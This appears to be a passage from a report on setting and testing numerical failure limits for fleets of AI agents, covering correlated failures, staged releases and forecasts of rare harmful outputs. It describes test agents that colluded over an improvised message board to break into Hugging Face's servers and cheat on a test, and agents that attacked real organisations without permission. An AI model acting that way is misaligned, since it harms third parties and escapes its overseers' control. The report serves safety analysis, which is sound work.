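|---|---|---|
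| 10^-6 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10^-7 (a hundred conditions at the airliner limit) | 100,000 | 11 |
| 10^-9 | 10 million | 1,100 |
| 3.8 × 10^-11 | 263 million | 30,000 |

A company that knew its agents had the airliner total of 10^-7 catastrophes per agent-hour could run only 11 of them. In practice, the rate is hard to establish. Suppose the company's 30,000 agents had run for a year without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, it could be 95 percent confident that the total rate was below 1.1 × 10^-8 per agent-hour, and at that rate it could run 100 agents. Whatever the fleet's size, a year without a catastrophe justifies running only one three-hundredth of it. To keep all 30,000 running, the company would need other evidence of safety, or would have to accept that the true rate might be as high as three catastrophes a year.

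### Actions that cannot be undone

Most of what agents do could not kill anyone, so it should not count as exposure to a catastrophic failure. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, gives a rough idea of how much should count. Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models.

| Finding | Share of actions |
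|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% |

If 0.8 percent of the billion decisions a month on Anthropic's internal platform were also irreversible, the agents there would take about 96 million irreversible actions a year. If only these actions could lead to a catastrophe, a target of one catastrophe a century, divided among a hundred conditions, would allow each condition a probability of about 10^-12 per irreversible action. This limit would be about 125 times looser than the limit per decision, but it would apply to 125 times fewer actions, so the permitted number of catastrophes would be the same.

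Counting this way is useful mainly because it helps a company decide where to put its safeguards. An agent that had to ask permission before every irreversible action would interrupt its user once in 125 actions, which users may tolerate. However, it is not always obvious whether an action is irreversible. A company can replace a password that an agent has published, but it cannot take back data that somebody copied in the meantime. Also, most emails to customers are irreversible but not dangerous.

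Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). The groups of similar actions with the highest average risk included planting hidden code that steals access keys (6.0), moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and installing fixes on live web applications (3.6). Anthropic believes that many of the apparent key thefts were security tests, and it cannot tell simulated actions from real ones. The risky groups are rare, but a rate per action averaged over all the harmless coding would understate their risk, just as an airliner's average risk per hour understates the risk of landing.

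The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when no one was. Involvement fell from 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks to 67 percent in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

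Monitoring works for mistakes that a person can still correct, which in software engineering is most of them. It protects much less well against irreversible actions, because the person has to step in before the action happens. If people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in others, about 0.2 percent of all actions would be irreversible with nobody involved, or roughly two million a month on a platform whose agents take a billion actions a month. A safety assessment could reasonably count human approval as reducing the risk, for example tenfold if tests showed that people catch nine dangerous actions out of ten. It should not assume, as aviation's analyses may, that the person always succeeds.

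### The case for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues examined numerical risk limits for AI in detail in 2024, when companies mostly based their thresholds on a model's capabilities. A capability threshold requires extra safety measures once a model can do a specified thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself.

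A strong argument for setting thresholds on risk rather than capability is that society cares about harm, and a capability is only a proxy for it. How much harm a capable model does depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let companies compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend their safety budgets consistently. Fixing the threshold in advance would make it harder for companies to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable. Regulators would not have to prescribe safety measures that might soon be out of date.

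The main argument against a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents, researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail, and companies know their models while governments know more about potential attackers. A model also has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee every consequence, so regulators would have to say which ones count. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

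To make low estimates harder to produce, Koessler and colleagues suggest that different people could each assess one step on the way to a disaster. For a biological attack, the steps are having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Multiplying these estimates as if the steps were independent has the same weakness as multiplying the failure rates of an airplane's backup systems. If each of five assessors puts one step at 10 percent, the product is 10^-5. But a group that manages the first step is probably more skilled than most. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the others, the result is 0.1 × 0.5^4, or about 0.6 percent, which is more than 600 times higher. The assessors would have to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

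Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A risk estimate above the limit could still have consequences, such as a duty to notify the board or the regulator. Risk thresholds could play a larger part if risk estimates become more reliable.

For agents, the objection about missing data is strong for catastrophes but much weaker for lesser failures. If regulators allowed a fleet of 30,000 agents to destroy one production database a year, three years without such a loss would show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet met the limit. Numerical limits for minor, major and perhaps hazardous failures could therefore work now, as long as companies counted and reported the failures. The figure of 3.8 × 10^-13 for a catastrophe cannot work as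 a test, but it is still useful for comparing designs and for showing how much more reliable they must be in a larger fleet.

### What companies and regulators use in 2026

Most companies had not adopted numerical limits by 2026. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could choose what kind of threshold to set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the resulting policies and gave one 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance even partly in numbers. That policy referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for AI help with biological weapons, as too imprecise to enforce consistently.

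Some company thresholds involve a quantity other than a failure rate. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A blog post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The threshold matters for agent fleets because faster research probably means more agents, but it does not limit how often an agent may fail. Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help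 other developers.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found no measurable definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the voluntary US framework for managing AI risk or China's rules. The European Commission does give a figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour for automated vehicles, but it is only indicative and doesn't cover other kinds of machine.

Levy and Perl propose closing the gap with a limit modeled on aviation's 10^-9. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. Engineers would then test the system on many slightly altered inputs, measure how close it comes to a wrong answer each time, and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The method does not require access to the model's internals, and it separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical work of checking that a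 system meets the limit.

The calculation assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, which lets it estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the tests. On networks of 300 artificial neurons, small enough for an exact count, the estimates differed from the true failure probabilities by less than 1 percent. But for a limit near 10^-13, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the far end of the curve, where there are no measurements, and a small departure from the assumed shape could change it by many orders of magnitude. The tests also cover random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and a wrong answer to one altered input is a much simpler failure than a long series of actions that ends in a destroyed database.

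## Allowing for one fault that affects many agents at once

A limit per agent-hour controls how often agents fail, but not how many fail at the same time. The limits calculated for a fleet of 30,000 agents treat every failure as a separate event. If all the agents run the same model, one flaw in it can make thousands of them do the same harmful thing on the same day.

### Twenty-six failures a year, or 30,000 at once

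Suppose that each agent has a 10^-7 chance per hour of destroying a production database. The fleet runs for 263 million agent-hours a year, so if the agents fail independently, they destroy

263,000,000 × 10^-7 = 26 databases a year

or about one every two weeks. Now suppose that the agents fail only when something makes all of them fail together, and that this happens at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. The average wait is 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, and then 30,000 databases disappear at once. The long-run average is again 26 a year, and the rate per agent-hour is the same.

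A shared fault may also affect only part of the fleet.

| Agents that fail together | Average time between events | Average failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 26 |
| 100 | 3.8 years | 26 |
| 700 | 27 years | 26 |
| 30,000 | 1,140 years | 26 |

These fleets are not equally safe. A company can help one customer rebuild a database every two weeks, but if 30,000 customers lost their databases on the same day, some would probably be hospitals or power companies, and there would not be enough engineers to help them all. The FAA similarly warns that airplane failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

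The severity scale proposed for agents allows the whole fleet one hazardous event a year, such as a destroyed database, so independent failures at 10^-7 per hour would happen 26 times as often as the limit allows. A joint failure that destroys 30,000 databases needs a stricter limit, even though one every 1,140 years is well within the hazardous limit. If hundreds of people died as a result, the event would count as mass harm, which the scale allows once in 10,000 years, and it would happen almost nine times too often.

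The service record would also mislead the company. It would notice the problem within weeks if failures were independent, but if they were joint, it would have a 99 percent chance of seeing none in ten years. By then its agents would have run for 2.6 billion hours, and the 3/n rule would seem to give an upper limit of 1.1 × 10^-9 failures per hour, almost 90 times lower than the true rate. The rule applies only if each agent-hour is a separate trial. If the agents can only fail together, running 30,000 of them for ten years provides no more evidence than running one for ten years, which supports a limit of only about 3 × 10^-5 per hour.

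### Whether one copy can check another

Companies often have one agent review another's work. If both are copies of the same model, they have the same weights, much as the three flight control computers at Taipei had the same software. Aviation's single-failure rule would count the two copies as one agent until someone showed that they fail independently.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both were copies of the same small model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90 percent). The correlation between their failures was 0.92, where 0 would mean they failed independently and 1 would mean they always failed together.

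A simple model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) helps to show what this means for a safety check. It assumes that all the agents behave identically with probability ρ, which equals the correlation, and independently the rest of the time. If each agent fails with probability p, then

chance that both fail = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × p²

The table assumes that each agent alone would make a dangerous mistake on 1,000 tasks in a million.

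| Correlation | Two agents both fail, per million tasks | Ten agents all fail, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 920 | 920 |

At a correlation of 0.92, the reviewer catches only 8 percent of the mistakes, and adding eight more reviewers barely helps. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the reviewer misses 11 times as many mistakes as an independent reviewer would.

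The experiment does not show that real reviewers are this bad. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one small model, and their figures imply that each copy failed on more than a third of its missions. Rare mistakes may overlap less or more than these did. Some of the overlap may also have arisen because the second agent worked from what the first one gave it. But sharing a model clearly mattered, because the overlap shrank when the researchers replaced one copy with a different model.

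Without evidence of how much two agents' failures depend on each other, the chance that both fail could be anywhere between zero and the failure rate of the better one, so a cautious assessment would assume the pair is no more reliable than the better agent alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against assuming a statistical model of this dependence, and prove that if the model is wrong, more data only makes engineers more confident in the wrong answer. They recommend running the agents together and counting how often both fail.

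### Using different models

Replacing one agent with a different model is the best-supported way to reduce the dependence between failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it did so in all six of their comparisons. Choosing a model from another company made no significant further difference.

Different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models on about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and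 colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this pattern holds, mixing models will give less protection as the models improve.

These percentages measure which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong, so they matter most when several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. If the 15 models had been independent and each had been right 80 percent of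 the time, a majority would have been right on 99.6 percent. Voting can even make a system worse, because two weak agents that fail on the same task can outvote a stronger one (*More Agents, More Reliable?*, 2026).

For a backup, how often all the models fail together matters more. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 37 would have missed about one question in 137 billion. Some of the 160 questions may have had the wrong official answer, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Most likely, some questions are hard for every model, just as some inputs caused several of the student-written programs that Knight and Leveson tested to fail.

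Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that several models may search the same corrupted index or use the same faulty tool, and will then agree on a wrong answer. Similarly, the FAA's list of possible common causes includes a failed sensor that supplies data to several systems.

A company therefore cannot judge independence by counting suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of providers or model families may overstate the real diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave. By the 3/n rule, to show that a reviewer misses no more than one dangerous mistake in a hundred, the reviewer would have to catch 300 such mistakes without missing any. At 10^-7 dangerous mistakes per agent-hour, a fleet of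 30,000 agents would take about 11 years to make that many. Testers could plant 300 mistakes instead, but the reviewer might find them easier to spot than real ones.

Dividing the fleet between two models helps less than giving each agent a reviewer that runs a different model. If each half can only fail as a whole, a joint failure affects 15,000 agents instead of 30,000, but joint failures happen twice as often because either model can fail. The expected number of agent failures stays the same, so the division helps only if 15,000 failures at once are much less harmful than 30,000.

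### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

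The agents' decisions to join were far from independent. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. After one agent reported an early success, the share of agents involved rose rapidly from about 20 percent. Many recognized the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the group find a way to cheat on the test.

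The agents shared several causes besides the model. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI also found that some of its models, including the internal one, had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, which left many copies ready to do the same thing when they got the chance.

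The agents then shared each discovery. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a leaked password. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would have it. If the agents share what they find, all 1,200 can use the password once any of them finds it, and there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will. The FAA calls this kind of spread a cascading effect and tells manufacturers to account for it when they analyze common causes.

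The harm was also greater than 700 separate failures would have caused. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over a long run. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Under the scale proposed for agents, this was probably one hazardous event. Recording it as 700 failures would exaggerate how often agents attack companies, but recording it as one without the number of agents would hide its size.

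The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can fail together, but weak evidence about how often customers' agents will do so. The tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. The counts are also approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and found that these agents made errors.

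### A separate limit for joint failures

A safety assessment for a fleet of agents should list a joint failure as a separate failure condition. Its severity class should reflect the harm if every agent that shares the cause fails, and its exposure should be the number of occasions on which the cause could occur.

The table shows what a limit of one catastrophe a century would mean for different kinds of exposure. The numbers of releases and changes are illustrative.

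| Exposure | Amount per year | Limit for one catastrophe a century | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 263 million | 3.8 × 10^-11 per agent-hour | Failures of single agents |
| Calendar hours | 8,760 | 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour | Outside causes, such as a misleading web page that many agents read |
| Model releases | 12 | 1 in 1,200 releases | Flaws that arrive with new weights |
| Changes to shared instructions or tools | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 changes | Mistakes that reach every agent with an update |

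A company that used all four rows would have to divide its allowance of one catastrophe a century among them, as aviation regulators divided theirs among a hundred failure conditions.

For a given severity, the limit per calendar hour stays the same as the fleet grows, because a misleading web page is no more likely to appear when more agents are running. But more agents may read it, so a joint failure that is hazardous in a fleet of 300 may be catastrophic in a fleet of 30,000. The company would then have to apply the limit for catastrophic failures, which is a hundred times stricter.

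The limits for catastrophic failures are too strict to confirm by waiting. By the 3/n rule, confirming a limit of 1 in 1,200 releases would take 3,600 releases without a joint failure, or 300 years at one release a month. Three years of records could confirm the looser limit for hazardous failures, so a company has a good reason to keep joint failures no worse than hazardous by limiting how many agents any one cause can reach.

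### Staged releases

A company can limit the reach of a new flaw by releasing a model to a few agents before the rest. For example, if it gives the model to 300 of its 30,000 agents for a week and a flaw in the new weights makes every copy fail on the first day, the company loses 300 databases instead of 30,000.

The same stage would miss many other faults. The 300 agents would run for 50,400 hours, so a week without failures would show only that individual agents fail less often than about once in 17,000 hours. The stage would also miss a joint fault triggered months later, such as by a particular date or a change in a tool.

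The case for staged releases rests mostly on this reasoning, because the Hugging Face incident is only indirect evidence for them. METR writes that the agents could organize such ambitious projects partly because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at once, some with enough budget to run for days. A smaller first group might have revealed the message board before hundreds of agents were using it.

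But an early warning helps only if someone acts on it. According to OpenAI, its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test on 27 June and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI paused some tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

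OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behavior. If they cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. A fleet of 30,000 agents that each make 45 decisions an hour would make about 1.35 million decisions in that hour. For actions that nobody can undo, limiting how many agents are exposed matters more than responding quickly.

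### Separate permissions

Separate permissions can keep one agent's mistake or discovery from spreading to all the others. Before the incident, many of OpenAI's test agents used the same login for a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests on 5 and 6 July and restricted how agents could use the service. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there, and they later used the service to reach the internet. Removing the shared login was sensible, but agents that still shared the service were not isolated.

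The FAA accepts partitioning, separation and isolation as ways to make failures independent, but it requires that no common cause disable both a part and the barrier meant to contain it. OpenAI's setup would have failed this requirement, because the service was a tool the agents could attack and also part of the barrier around them. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest tests, and its report recommends several overlapping, independent controls. The incident supports that recommendation but does not show how well the new controls work.

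Permissions also do not make a harmful decision less likely. Even if each of 30,000 agents can reach only its own customer's database, a flaw in the model they share can still destroy all 30,000 databases. Preventing that requires a limit on the whole fleet, such as a program that allows ten database deletions an hour and then waits for a person to approve more. The program should not be another copy of the model, since the same fault might affect it too.

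In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of its products. But every copy receives the same instructions, so a web page or a message from another agent that causes one copy to ignore them may do the same to the rest. A company therefore cannot count the instructions as a safeguard that fails independently in each agent.

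## Estimating how often deployed agents fail badly

A failure limit can serve as a test only if a company can show that its agents meet it. The most direct evidence is a long series of runs without a failure, but the rarer the failure, the more runs this takes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from small samples.

### How far test runs reach

The table applies the 3/n rule to test runs of one agent-hour each. It compares the results with the limits proposed earlier for a fleet of 30,000 agents, which runs for 263 million agent-hours a year.

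| Test runs without a failure of the class in question | Upper bound per agent-hour | Failures a year in the fleet at that rate | Strictest limit the runs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^-3 | 790,000 | None |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^-4 | 79,000 | None |
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | 790 | Minor (10,000 a year) |
| 100 million | 3 × 10^-8 | 8 | Major (100 a year) |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10^-9 | 0.8 | Hazardous (1 a year) |
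| 80 billion | 3.8 × 10^-11 | 0.01 | Catastrophic (1 in 100 years) |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. Tests of that size could not show that an agent meets even the minor limit.

Testers can greatly reduce the amount of testing they need by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose that an agent has an opportunity to delete a production database once in 10,000 agent-hours. To support the hazardous limit, testers would then need about 79,000 simulated opportunities without a deletion, instead of 790 million hours of ordinary work. That is feasible, but the result depends on the estimate of one opportunity in 10,000 hours. If opportunities come up ten times as often, the expected number of deletions is also ten times as high. The method also covers only dangers that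 somebody has listed.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn something from tests in which nothing went wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behavior its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows, and their method uses this pattern to forecast what will happen in a much larger set:

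1. Testers collect, say, 1,000 queries of the kind that users will send.
2. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p. They can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or use the model's own word probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer.
3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
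5. They extend the line to rarer queries, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score they find there back into a probability.

For example, suppose that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the one-in-1,000 query has one of 10^-4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the points lie on a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

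| Query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but a million users' queries would probably produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the average error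 was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge, however, that such answers may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

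The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, which would not hold if users changed their approach when a request fails. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Anthropic's internal agents make about 12 billion decisions a year, so forecasting a year of use from 10,000 test decisions would require extrapolating by a factor of more than a million.

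### Forecasts that came out too low

Later work suggests that the method is less reliable on queries from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

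They explain that the highest scores may not lie on a straight line, and that a small test may miss a whole kind of dangerous input. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, in which case its ten highest scores give no information about such prompts. A deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred. The queries in the original study probably varied less than real ones, because one model wrote all the queries about each substance from a single instruction. That may be why the forecasts did better there.

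Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, so the typical error shrank by a factor of only about 1.8. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies use as agents.

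A model with predictable failures is not necessarily safe. In one run, Schwarzer and Niekum left out the precautions that stop training from making the model riskier. The forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

The forecasts need an accurate elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost by sampling from a copy of the model that they had deliberately made less safe. They then corrected for the difference by weighting each answer:

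weight = chance that the real model gives this answer ÷ chance that the unsafe copy gives it

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 10^-4. With 500 answers from the real model, testers would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing any harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to get matching results.

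Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely words. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For the safest of the five models, the rate rose from 0.3 percent to 17.9 percent.

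Small changes in wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing out a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, a factor of 300 million, so testing only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

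Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also used a less safe copy of the model, but blended its word probabilities with the real model's in different proportions. As the blend moved toward the real model, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to estimate the real model's rate. They needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to separate requests the model would never comply with in 100,000 attempts from those it would comply with at least once. They tested the method on one small model and measured how well it sorted requests, not how accurate its estimates were.

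A similar 30-fold saving in runs for agents would let a company support the hazardous limit with 26 million agent-hours of testing, but the catastrophic limit would still take 2.6 billion. The weighting would also be harder to apply, because the weights for all of an agent's many steps have to be multiplied together, and a few runs with very large weights could then determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, which a company has for its own models but an outside auditor may not.

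### From a safety objective to a test

Engineers can also start with the limit and work out how well each part of a system has to perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an airplane system that warns the crew when they taxi toward an area closed to aircraft. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images. Pilots also watch for the signs, so losing the warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. After dividing this limit among the possible causes and allowing for two signs on an average flight, Pai sets a limit of 2 × 10^-4 for missing a sign.

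The camera supplies 12 images as the airplane approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in seven or more is

792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 + smaller terms = 5 × 10^-5

which is four times better than required. A network that is right only 90 percent of the time can therefore meet the limit. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent test images would show its accuracy precisely enough.

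The misses are not independent, though, because the 12 images show the same sign from almost the same place. If the network missed a sign either in every image or in none, the chance of missing it would be one in ten, 2,000 times higher. Pai therefore assumes independence only to set the requirement, and says that engineers must check the finished system with realistic sequences of images. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit directly.

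The same approach can produce modest targets for an agent's safeguards. Suppose that 30,000 agents would destroy 26 databases a year if nothing stopped them, and that the limit is one a year. A filter on their commands can then miss at most one in 26 of these deletions. Catching about 80 realistic test deletions in a row would be enough evidence that the filter meets this target, as long as real deletions were no harder to spot.

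Levy and Perl's certification method estimates how often a model gives wrong answers to slightly altered inputs. Their hypothetical example is a car's automatic braking system with a limit of 10^-9 failures per operating hour. The regulator divides this limit among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. If glare had a third of the limit and were present one hour in a hundred, the system could fail 3.3 × 10^-8 times per hour of glare. But the developer compares this hourly limit with the chance of missing a pedestrian in a single altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the method needs a conversion like Pai's.

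It also needs an enormous amount of data. To draw a conclusion about all images from a sample, Levy and Perl add a margin calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed:

images needed = ln(1 ÷ chance of being wrong) ÷ (2 × margin²)

With a margin of 10^-9 and a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion images with no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept, without test results from a real vehicle.

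When researchers added random typing errors to the input, language models' scores often did not follow the bell curve that the method assumes. The estimates were still close. In one case the method estimated 94.44 percent correct, and the true value was 94.61 percent. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when a model fails 5 percent of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

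### Failures observed in 2026

Direct observations of agents come from very different conditions. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations on the internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes two challenges rather than one and reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

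The test conditions made such behavior more likely. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block misuse for hacking. The most serious incident was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

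Models took unauthorized action in ten of the 122 runs, or 8 percent, and with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. The 8 percent is an average over seven models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one or two runs, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other eight or nine. If the 122 runs were divided equally among the models, Mythos 5 had about 17 and took unauthorized action in roughly half of them.

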